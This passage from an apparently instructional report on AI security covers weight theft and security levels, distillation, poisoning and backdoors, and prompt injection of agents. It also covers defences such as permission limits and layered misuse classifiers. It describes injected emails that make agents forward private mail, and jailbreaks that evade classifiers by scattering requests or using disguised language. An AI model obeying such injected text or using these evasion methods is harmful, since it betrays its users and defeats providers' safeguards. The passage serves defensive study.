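This limit is a problem for a public service because its answers are outgoing data too. If a million customers each receive 10 kilobytes of text a day, about 1,700 words, they use up the whole 10 GB. A popular product sends out far more than that, and a thief could hide pieces of the weights in seemingly ordinary answers. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this control. Some called it incredibly useful and compatible with normal work, while others said it was ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate use.

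Whether a tight cap on outgoing data is practical depends largely on which machines it covers. It suits a research cluster or an unreleased model, because the people using them can usually manage with small outputs. On machines that serve customers, the provider has to rely more on interfaces that can send only text and on people who watch that text for odd patterns.

### Preparing for SL5

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Sella Nevo, who led that work, has since proposed a national programme to reach SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* justifies the programme partly by the threat from state hackers and from weaker attackers whom AI will make more dangerous.

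The most detailed plan so far is version 0.1 of a draft standard, published in March 2026 by Thiergart and colleagues. They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose contributors include security staff from AI companies. The group wants those companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore concentrates on things that take longer than six months to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting.

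The company would keep the model's weights in "weight enclaves", small isolated networks that each occupy a single building and run only code it has tested and signed. Hardware would limit how much data could leave an enclave, and larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted discs or drives. Researchers would work on a wider network around the enclaves, which would have no connection to the outside world either.

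A company can't sell access to a model from a network with no outside connection. Thiergart and colleagues accept this because they mainly have in mind a model that automates AI research, which would be valuable even if used only inside the company. For public services, RAND had suggested sealed devices that hold the weights and can only answer requests and accept limited further training, but it knew of no such device. The enclaves may also rule out training one model across several sites, since the sites would need to exchange far more data than the limits allow.

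Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has corrupted. They also doubt whether encryption can protect long-distance links against the strongest states. Their draft is a serious start on the engineering, but it doesn't yet show that SL5 is achievable.

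A rival that can't get the weights may steal the methods for making them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's scale to this know-how, which they call algorithmic insights. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, so a stolen method can save a rival much time and money. Limits on outgoing data don't prevent this kind of theft, because an employee can give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. That slows research, so a company may reasonably choose SL4 for its weights and a lower level for its know-how.

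### The gap between need and practice

Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at its thresholds for novel chemical or biological weapons and for automated research. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to meet it alone. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as its current ones to more uses of the model.

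When Anthropic (2026) explained this division in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy*, it illustrated how hard the higher levels are by quoting RAND's judgement that SL5 is not currently possible. The quotation is accurate, but it only weakly supports not promising SL4, because RAND did not call SL4 impossible. RAND expected SL4 to be expensive and to slow people down, so the case against promising it has to rest on cost and competition.

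The obvious reply is that a threshold loses its purpose without matching security. The threshold marks the ability at which a stolen model would become much more dangerous, so a company that passes it without improving security has recorded the danger but done nothing more to prevent theft. Anthropic partly accepts this argument. It could have defined its higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but it declined because that would undermine the spirit of the policy.

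Whether competition excuses weaker security at a company depends on how far ahead the company is. If three companies have equally capable models, a spy service can steal from the least protected one, so extra security spending by the most careful company does little to protect the world. If one company is far ahead, a spy service can't steal a comparable model elsewhere, so whether the capability spreads depends largely on that company's security. Anthropic's policy partly reflects this. If Anthropic has a model that automates AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it commits to delay development and release as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The commitment ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

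OpenAI gives a fairly full list of its protections for unreleased weights. It encrypts them in storage and in transit, requires several people to approve access, limits how often staff can use the interfaces, and screens employees and contractors. It also runs models in closed environments that restrict outgoing connections by default. These are the right kinds of control, and several resemble RAND's SL3 measures. But OpenAI doesn't say how many people have access or how much data can leave, and it doesn't claim to meet any of RAND's security levels. An outsider can't tell from the list whether these controls would stop a crime syndicate, let alone a state.

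OpenAI's outside checks include penetration tests, ISO 27001 certification and a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an accountant examines whether a company's stated controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit could reveal that a company ignored its own approval rule, but it isn't designed to find out whether an intelligence service could get in. Anthropic's policy provides for an outside review about once a year of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were good.

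Practice may sometimes have lagged well behind the published lists. In *Security*, an undated talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker said that model weights were sometimes still on researchers' own laptops. This is thin evidence because the speaker named no company, but any company where it is true falls short of SL2.

Other dangerous industries don't leave security to companies' own accounts of it. A separate RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care sectors get companies to follow security rules found that a working system needs clear requirements, a capable institution in charge, someone to verify compliance and some means of enforcing it. Outsiders who want to compare AI companies should press for verification first. They would learn more from a confidential test by a team with experience of state hacking, with published findings on which class of attacker the team simulated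 and whether it reached the weights, than from another page describing controls.

### Copying a model through its answers

A competitor can also copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers. The copy is inexact. It does best on the kinds of tasks that the competitor's questions covered, and its performance also depends on how good the competitor's model was before this training.

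RAND's 38 routes to model theft include distillation and a more direct method called model extraction, in which the attacker calculates the actual weights from the model's answers. Researchers have used extraction to recover one part of several OpenAI models through ordinary customer access. It is uncertain whether anyone could extract a whole model, and the opinions of RAND's experts ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

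Most of the controls described so far do nothing against distillation, because the copier uses the product in the normal way. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If the answers averaged 4 KB, they totaled about 64 GB, which even the 10 GB daily cap from the example above would have let through in a week.

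The pattern of requests can reveal distillation. Thousands of near-identical programming questions from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, suggest that somebody is building a training set, even if each question is unremarkable on its own. RAND therefore recommends adding up activity across all of a customer's sessions, and across all customers at a given time. Another sign is prompts designed to make a model write out its full reasoning, which is better training material than the final answer alone. Google's threat report of February 2026 described a campaign that sent Gemini more than 100,000 such prompts.

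Innocent customers also show these signs. A company that tests a model on a large set of questions, or uses it to sort a million documents, sends many similar requests. The provider can limit each account's use, hide the model's reasoning or make small random changes to the output, but all of these measures make the product worse for honest users. Limits per account also fail against a copier with thousands of accounts. RAND considers defences of this kind less reliable than ordinary security measures.

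How much effort to put into preventing distillation depends on what the copier would gain. In 2024 Anthropic stopped requiring protection against distillation under its basic security standard, reasoning that the models covered by that standard had not reached dangerous levels of ability. Distillation of such models is mostly a commercial problem, but it becomes a safety problem when the copied skill is dangerous, since the new model may not refuse any requests.

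On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it as standard practice in talks in July.

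Sources disagree about how much of China's AI progress distillation explains. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), Reuters quoted an unnamed US official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much the copied answers helped. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the answers and compare the results. The Chinese companies could do this, but they have little reason to publish what they find. American companies benefit if people believe their rivals succeeded by copying. Until better evidence appears, it is safer to treat copying as one factor among several, because a company also needs skilled staff, computing power and a good model of its own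 to make use of the answers.

The provider of the flaw-finding model needs to know whether a customer could collect enough working exploits to train a model that writes them for anybody, but it doesn't have to resolve that argument. Under its threat model, the provider already restricts exploit writing to customers whose identity and work it has checked, which also makes such a collection harder to assemble. It should also limit how many exploits each of these customers can request, and look into accounts that keep reaching the limit.

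## Securing a deployed AI system against attack

An attacker can turn a deployed AI system against its users without access to the model's weights. For most organisations this is the main security problem, because they rent their model or download a free one and have no secret weights to guard. They control what the model reads, which tools it can use and who checks its work. The Secure area of NIST's Cyber AI Profile lists the results they should achieve, but they need to know how the attacks work to choose measures.

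### NIST's map of attacks

NIST's standard taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goal, access and knowledge. The stages are training and deployment. An attacker may want to stop other people using the system (availability), make it produce wrong results (integrity) or obtain confidential information (privacy). For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions.

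The attacker's access is the most useful of these to the system's operator, because it shows where to put a barrier. Some attacks need control of the training data or the model, and others need only an ordinary account. An attacker who can edit a web page or send an email that the system will read doesn't even need an account.

An attacker's knowledge of an AI system ranges from "black-box", where they see only the system's answers, to "white-box", where they know everything about it. An organisation that runs an open-weight model should assume attackers have white-box knowledge, since anyone can download the same weights and practise on them. Closed models are not entirely safe either, because some attacks developed on open models also work on closed ones.

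| Attack | When it happens | Access the attacker needs | What it damages | How it may show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | Training, including later training on an organisation's own examples | Some of the training data | Mainly integrity | Wrong answers on one subject or after one phrase, with normal results elsewhere |
| Tampered components | Before installation, or during an update | A model file, software library or plug-in | Integrity and privacy, and sometimes the computer that loads the file | A file that differs from the publisher's version, or unexpected network connections |
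| Manipulated inputs | Deployment | The ability to submit an input | Integrity | Confident mistakes on inputs that look normal to people |
| Extraction of private data | Deployment | Ordinary questions | Privacy | Requests to repeat or complete text, but often nothing unusual |
| Prompt injection | Deployment | A message, document or web page that the system reads | Availability, integrity or privacy | Actions unrelated to what the user asked for |

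Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) keep this arrangement in the November draft of the next edition, which is open for comment until 18 December. The draft is mainly about attacks on agents, and NIST has given these a separate index. The draft's categories could still change, so a risk register that uses them should record the edition.

### Poisoned data and tampered components

Developers train large models on text from a vast number of websites. Some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a domain on the list and replace its content before the developer downloads it. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by providing a hash of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. After downloading a file, the developer recalculates its hash and checks it against the published one.

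Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that triggers behaviour the attacker chose. Ordinary tests will probably miss it because the testers don't know the phrase. Vassilev and colleagues report that attackers may need to control only a small share of the training data, and that some backdoors survive later safety training. An organisation therefore can't rely on its own further training to remove a backdoor from a model it got from someone else.

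A hospital that never trains a model can still be attacked through the documents its chatbot searches. Many chatbots search a store of documents and give the results to the model, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Researchers have shown that one specially written document in such a store can change the system's answers. The hospital should limit who can add documents and record where each one came from, so that it can trace a bad answer and remove its source.

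Model files need the same care as any other software download. Some common formats can contain code that runs when a computer opens the file, while safer formats hold only the weights and related data. Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, built a scanner that enforces safe formats and checks hashes. In trials with a 20-billion-parameter open model, it blocked a file in an unsafe format and another in which testers had changed one byte.

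These checks are useful, but the trials covered only two planted faults, both of a kind that a scanner can recognise exactly. A matching hash shows that the file is the one the publisher released, but that file could still be harmful. The scanner also runs the model to look for signs of backdoors and contaminated data, and Nathanson and colleagues treat those results as leads to investigate, not as proof of safety. They had earlier tried a "bill of materials", a list of everything that went into a model, on a working system. The list did not show how the parts might combine into a weakness, and many entries depended on what the publisher chose to disclose.

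### Manipulated inputs and private data

An attacker who can't change a model may still be able to find inputs that it gets wrong. In a well-known case, small changes to a stop sign made an image classifier classify it as a speed limit sign. An AI tool that sorts a hospital's security alerts has the same kind of weakness, since an intruder may be able to adjust malicious activity until the tool rates it as harmless.

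Developers can make a model more resistant to manipulated inputs by training it on them, but this often lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs. Detecting manipulated inputs is no easier, because a method that reliably recognised them could also be used to classify them correctly. It is safer to base an important decision on more than one source of information, so that a hospital, for example, doesn't ignore an intrusion just because one tool gave it a low score.

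An AI system can leak private data from its training data or from material it has open at the time. Vassilev and colleagues cite tests in which some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, although the models sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. Attackers extracted more when they already knew part of the text. In other tests, a few fixed questions recovered more than 60% of the hidden instructions that developers had given some models.

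These rates come from older models, but the remedy doesn't depend on them. The hospital should assume that a user can get the chatbot to disclose anything it can read. If the chatbot looks up appointments, the appointment database should check who the patient is and return only that patient's records. Telling the model not to mention other patients is a much weaker protection.

### Why prompt injection resists a complete fix

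A language model receives its instructions and its data in the same input. When someone asks an email agent to summarise a message, the software combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of the message into one input for the model. If the message contains a sentence that reads like an instruction, the model may follow it.

Attackers once exploited a similar weakness in databases by typing commands into web forms, which the database then ran. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no equivalent way to separate the two. Developers can put markers around untrusted text and train the model to give that text less authority. This helps, but the markers are also text, and training makes the model likely to respect them without guaranteeing that it will.

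An agent must also act on some of the data it reads, and that data may be false. A fraudulent invoice can contain the same kinds of details as a genuine one, such as an amount, a deadline and an account number. Even a model that could perfectly separate instructions from data would still have to determine whether the account number was genuine.

NIST calls a prompt injection direct when it comes from the system's own user, as in a jailbreak, and indirect when a third party plants it in material the system reads. The user is often the victim of an indirect injection. Researchers have made systems forward private emails, give false summaries and waste time on pointless tasks. An email could also contain instructions for an agent to send copies of that email to everyone in the user's address book.

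Many organisations add a detector, usually another model that scans incoming text for suspicious instructions. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attackers can fool detectors too, and that a detector may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. A detector will stop some attacks, but the rest of the system has to be safe when the detector misses one.

### How often attacks succeed

How often attacks succeed in a test depends heavily on who wrote them. In January 2025 the U.S. AI Safety Institute published experiments on an agent that used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack took over the agent in 11% of cases, while a new attack that specialists developed for the test succeeded in 81%. Repeating the attacks up to 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%.

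Persistence mattered even more in a public competition run by Zou and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 agents break their rules, and just over 60,000 succeeded, or roughly 3%. Yet nearly every agent broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

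1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success and attempts are independent, an attacker has a 46% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 100. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some tasks are harder than others. Even so, a supplier that quotes a 3% success rate should also disclose how many tries each attacker had.

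Published defences have done badly against attackers who know about them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each one. These attacks got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. A buyer should ask whether the people who tested a defence had time to study it and try to break it.

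The choice of model also affects security. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026) includes results from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the U.S. AI Safety Institute. CAISI found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were easier to hijack than leading American ones. Because CAISI also has a mandate to promote American AI standards, the comparison would be worth repeating independently. By January 2026, CAISI had also reported security flaws to three leading American AI companies, which fixed all of them. These included a chain of flaws that could compromise ChatGPT's agent mode.

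Newer models have since replaced all those used in these tests, so the percentages are a poor guide to the agents on sale now. The effects of new attacks and repeated attempts are more likely to persist in newer models, and an organisation should include both when testing its own system.

### What NIST's proof establishes

In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no fixed set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. The proof, by NIST's Apostol Vassilev, adapts a method from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) treats a system's safeguards as a checker that accepts a statement only when it can verify a proof of that statement.

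The argument starts with the statement that no program of length *n* or less can print a given prompt. This is true of infinitely many hostile prompts, because there are only finitely many programs that short, and anyone can keep making new hostile prompts by adding harmless words to an existing one.

Suppose the checker could verify the statement for at least one of them. Someone could then write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until the checker accepts a proof for some prompt, and then prints that prompt. The program barely grows as *n* grows, because *n* appears in it only as a number, and a million takes only seven digits to write. For a large enough *n*, the program is shorter than *n* but prints a prompt that no program that short can print. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify the statement for any prompt.

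From this, Vassilev concludes that some hostile prompts will evade any fixed policy, but the mathematics does not prove that. The unprovable statements are about the length of programs, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program length. For example, no hostile prompt gets through a system that refuses every request or one that accepts only ten harmless commands.

The practical conclusion also depends on the premise that language is too ambiguous for fixed rules to separate harmful requests from harmless ones while keeping the system useful. Vassilev supports this premise with examples, such as a question about how people break the encryption banks use, which could come from a historian, a student or a thief. The test results above also support it, and they are better evidence about real products than the theorem is.

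The first version of the theorem assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. A second version covers real systems, which limit the length of a prompt. Testing every possible prompt for such a system is possible in principle, but it would take more computing power than exists on Earth. Vassilev also assumes that a policy has far fewer rules than there are possible prompts.

Neither version shows how to find a prompt that works or how long the search would take, which leaves room for defence. If an organisation keeps searching for new attacks and blocking them, an attacker has to keep finding others. In NIST's announcement of the proof, Vassilev recommends constant testing by specialists who act as attackers, continuous updates, and preparation to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make a successful attack cost more than attackers can afford. This economic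 argument is weakest where a single success would be worth millions, so limiting the damage matters most in those cases.

### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

An agent without access to the payment system can't send money, even if an attacker gets it to try. Permission limits work even when every detector fails, because ordinary software, not the model, enforces them. A hospital agent that sorts invoices should be able to read one mailbox, not all of the hospital's email, and it usually doesn't need to delete anything or write to outside addresses.

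Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent should have at most two of three properties in one session: it reads untrusted material, it can reach private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate with the outside world. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. The rule is rough, since an agent with only two of the properties can still cause harm, but it is a quick way to identify the systems that need the most attention.

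Separating untrusted content from the parts of a system that can act takes more work. In a system that processes emailed invoices, for example, one model reads the invoice but has no tools and can only fill in a form with a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. Ordinary software checks that each field has the right format and matches a purchase order. Another part of the system, which has no access to the email, prepares the payment. An attacker can still put a false amount on the invoice, but a hidden instruction never reaches the part that can act on it.

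The drawback is that some tasks don't fit on a form. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) built a more flexible system on the same principle in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. It completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. That reduction seems acceptable for an agent that handles money, but perhaps not for one that only drafts replies for a person to edit.

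The organisation can require a person's approval for consequential actions. The approver should see the supplier's details from the hospital's own records. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, one hidden instruction can deceive both the agent and the approver. Requests also have to be rare enough that people read them, because someone who approves 300 payments a day will soon approve them without checking.

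### Turning the measures into controls

Security teams and auditors usually work from catalogues of controls. NIST's main catalogue is SP 800-53, and the companion series Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) adapts it to AI. In January 2026 NIST listed agents, large language models, prediction and classification as the subjects of the series. Until the relevant overlay is final, an organisation can use the existing controls directly and treat any draft as advice.

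The UK government published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. The code has 13 principles covering AI systems from design to disposal, and it separates the duties of developers from those of the organisations that operate the systems. ETSI, a European standards body, turned the code into a technical specification, TS 104 223, and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. A buyer can require a supplier to meet the standard in a contract, and that requirement is easier to enforce than a general promise of good security.

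| Measure | Closest SP 800-53 control | UK code principle |
|---|---|---|
| Give the agent only the permissions it needs | AC-6, least privilege | Design for security as well as performance |
| Have a person approve consequential actions | AC-5, separation of duties | Enable human responsibility |
| Check model files and software before loading them | SI-7, integrity of software and information | Secure the supply chain |
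| Attack the system in tests, and repeat the tests | CA-8, penetration testing | Test and evaluate |
| Block newly found attacks and install fixes | SI-2, flaw remediation | Maintain security updates |
| Watch for actions unrelated to the user's request | SI-4, system monitoring | Monitor the system's behaviour |

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, modelled on the ATT&CK catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks. A team can use it to plan tests and can describe incidents using its names for techniques, so that other organisations recognise them. Nathanson and colleagues used ATLAS to organise their file checks.

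In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) judged that ATLAS did not cover systems in which several agents use tools, and that NIST's taxonomy covered them only in part. They gave Cisco's own framework a "yes" in every row of the same comparison, so the ratings are best read as a list of gaps to check. Teams that have to satisfy several frameworks can save some work with the *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. The crosswalk links 51 weaknesses in generative AI to controls in 25 frameworks.

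### A risk-register entry for a payment agent

Suppose a hospital's finance office has an agent that reads the invoice mailbox and pays suppliers. The agent has all three properties in Meta's rule. The figures below are invented, but the hospital could measure each of these quantities.

About 200 emails with hidden payment instructions get through the spam filter each year, and the agent obeys 3% of them. A false payment averages $40,000. Without further controls, the expected loss is:

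200 × 3% × $40,000 = $240,000 a year

The hospital then requires staff to confirm every new or changed bank account by calling the supplier on a number already on file. In drills, staff wrongly approve 5% of false changes, so the check reduces the expected loss to $12,000. If attackers found a way to fool the agent 60% of the time, twenty times as often as before, the loss would return to $240,000 even with the calls.

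| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider uses the invoice agent to steal money |
| Cause | The agent reads emails from anyone, can't reliably tell instructions from data, and has access to the payment system |
| Consequence | An average loss of $40,000 per false payment, late payments to real suppliers, and possible disclosure of emails |
| Likelihood | About six hijacks a year, with a false payment about once every three years after controls |
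| Controls | Payments only to confirmed accounts; a telephone check for every new or changed account; a daily limit on total payments; no outgoing email; a switch that stops all payments |
| Evidence | The latest test, in which the agent obeyed 30 of 1,000 hostile emails, some of them written for this agent; the latest drill, in which staff approved 2 of 40 false changes; monthly checks that the payment limit works |
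| Owner | The head of finance operations, who can stop the agent without asking anyone |
| Remaining risk | About $12,000 a year, accepted by the finance director |
| Review | Every three months, and after any change of model, new permission or successful attack |

The drill result is the least certain figure in the entry, because two mistakes in 40 are consistent with a true error rate anywhere from 1% to 17%. At 17%, the expected loss would be about $40,000 a year. More drills would narrow the range of error rates at little expense. The calculation also depends on the agent and the staff failing independently, which they do only if the caller uses the number on file and not the one in the email.

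The owner works in finance because that department loses the money and can decide to pay invoices by hand for a week. The IT department or the supplier may run most of the controls, but neither should accept the remaining risk on the hospital's behalf. When the entry moves up to senior managers, as in the process that Witte describes, a loss stated in dollars also lets them compare the risk with ordinary invoice fraud, which they couldn't do if the entry rated prompt injection as "medium".

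## Detecting and blocking malicious use

Providers can rarely tell from one request whether a customer means harm, so they run several checks in sequence. The first checks need little enough computing power to run on every conversation. Later checks cover fewer conversations but use more evidence, and people investigate the most serious cases.

Some checks stop an answer before the customer receives it. Others only flag a conversation for review, which may happen hours or weeks later. Flagging is enough against a spammer who needs thousands of answers, but the review comes too late if a single answer, such as a working exploit, does the damage.

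| Stage | What it examines | What it blocks at once | What it only flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Nothing; it defines what is forbidden | Nothing | Nothing |
| Classifiers | A request and its answer | Answers that score above a set limit | Borderline exchanges |
| Probes | The model's internal activity as it writes | Usually nothing without a second check | Suspicious exchanges, for a stronger classifier |
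| Automated summaries | Many conversations together | Nothing | Groups of conversations that look like misuse |
| Grouped evidence | An account's history, or similar requests from several accounts | Further requests, in some designs | Accounts and groups, for investigators |
| Human investigation | Whole accounts and outside evidence | Nothing in real time, though investigators can close accounts | Weaknesses that the earlier stages should fix |

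### The written policy

A usage policy sets out what customers may not do and how the provider may respond to violations. ConductAtlas' *Safeguards Team Monitoring and Enforcement* reproduces the clause that lets Anthropic slow, suspend or end a customer's access, and block or change the model's answers.

A provider's usage policy does not block misuse until the provider turns it into rules that a program can apply. A program can usually recognise a request for ransomware from its text, but applying a rule about purpose, such as a ban on breaking into other people's computers, also requires information about the account.

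Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic's cyber safeguards on its most capable models block individual requests for clearly prohibited work, such as developing ransomware or stealing data in bulk. The company uses a verification programme for the riskier kinds of work that both attackers and defenders do.

Providers can respond to suspected misuse in several ways. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), the company may block an answer, pass the request to a less capable model or escalate the case. Using a less capable model is a useful compromise when the evidence of misuse is weak, because it still gives an innocent customer some help while limiting the help an attacker can get.

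### Constitutional Classifiers in 2025

The best-documented classifiers are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which are designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the first version. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it allowed explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model that had not been trained to refuse then wrote example requests and answers for each category. The team translated and reworded these examples, added known jailbreak techniques, and trained two classifiers on the results.

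One classifier checked the request. The other scored the answer again after every token (a word or part of a word) and cut it off if the score passed a limit. A customer might therefore see the harmless opening of an answer but not the rest. To cover a new threat, the company can edit the list and generate new examples.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly every question in a field. The testers tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered in even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent testers up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the output.

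Testing for a universal jailbreak makes sense if the concern is an attack by a beginner, who needs many answers and can't tell good ones from bad. The test is less informative about an expert who needs only one answer, and testers did extract some harmful information.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests to be practical for everyday use. A later version increased the share of real traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The 3,000-hour figure describes the prototype, not this later version.

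### The 2026 successor

Further testing exposed two general weaknesses. Attackers could get a forbidden request past the request classifier by scattering it through harmless material. They could also have the model answer in disguised language that the answer classifier didn't detect. These tricks make the model less capable, but by varying amounts. On a hard science test, its score fell from 74% to 49% under one attack and to 32% under another, so a better attack might weaken it very little.

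In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced separate request and answer classifiers with one that reads both together. The single classifier was harder to fool but used 50% more compute. They then added a first check that used less compute, initially a smaller classifier and later a probe.

A probe uses a model's activations, the many internal numbers that the model already computes for each token as it writes. The probe multiplies each number by a weight learned from examples and adds up the results to get a harmfulness score. It then averages the score over nearby tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger the probe. For one open model, researchers calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

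In the final design, the probe watches every exchange. If its score passes a limit, a separate classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The system refuses only if the final score is too high. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%.

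| Design | Added computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious failures found | Attack attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

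In about 1,736 hours of testing, the final design had only one serious failure, defined as an attack that got more than five of the eight target questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. No attack got all eight answered in that much detail.

The reduction in computation is large and convincing. The gain in robustness is less certain because the tests found so few serious failures. At the 2025 design's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 3.7 serious failures on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The researchers also changed the questions and rewards between some tests.

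The size of the improvement in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare a refusal rate of 0.05% with the original paper's 0.38%, but their rebuilt version of the 2025 design refused only 0.073%. Both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The probe was more likely than the separate classifier to flag harmless scientific requests.

Determined experts can still bypass such designs. Outside the reward programme, specialists with automated tools found universal jailbreaks for the third design in the table, though only with substantial effort. These results all concern weapons. Cyber misuse is probably harder to filter because many customers look for software flaws as part of their ordinary work, whereas very few have an ordinary reason to purify a nerve agent.

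### Why most alerts are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alerts when misuse is rare. Suppose a provider handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 950 correct alerts and about 100,000 false ones.

| | Malicious | Innocent | Share that is malicious |
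|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 950 | About 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Still flagged after a second stage | 855 | About 1,000 | 46% |

The second stage in the table flags 90% of the malicious conversations it receives and 1% of the innocent ones. It misses 95 malicious conversations but removes 99,000 false alerts. If each case takes ten minutes to review, 39 people can review the remaining alerts in an eight-hour day. Without the second stage, the provider would need more than 2,000 reviewers.

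These results assume that the two stages make errors independently, but both may wrongly flag the same harmless material, such as a student's homework about malware. If the second stage wrongly flagged 1% of all innocent conversations, it would make a million mistakes a day, enough to include all 100,000 of the first stage's false alerts. Depending on the overlap, between zero and 100,000 false alerts could reach reviewers. If the second stage passed on 20% of the first stage's false alerts, reviewers would get 20,000 of them, and only 4% of their cases would be real.

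The overlap between the two stages' misses has little effect on how many malicious conversations they catch together. If the stages would catch 95% and 90% of the 1,000 malicious conversations when used alone, together they catch between 850 and 900.

A provider can reduce the overlap by giving the second stage different information from the first. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why the combination worked so well. But they measured this on jailbreak attempts, so the result is weak evidence about innocent conversations, where overlap does the most harm. A provider should test the whole sequence on ordinary traffic rather than estimate its error rate by multiplying those of its stages.

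The number of false positives also limits what a provider can reasonably do automatically. A system that refuses 0.05% of 100 million daily conversations refuses 50,000 a day, and at most 1,000 of those could be malicious in this example. That may be tolerable when a customer loses only one answer and can rephrase the question, but a provider could not justify closing 50,000 accounts a day on the same evidence.

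### Summaries of many conversations

Some misuse looks harmless when each conversation is viewed alone. In Anthropic's example, an agent that clicks a button on a website might be testing the site or might belong to a click farm that defrauds advertisers. To tell the difference, the company has a model summarise individual interactions and then summarise groups of those summaries, so reviewers can look for suspicious patterns without reading everything.

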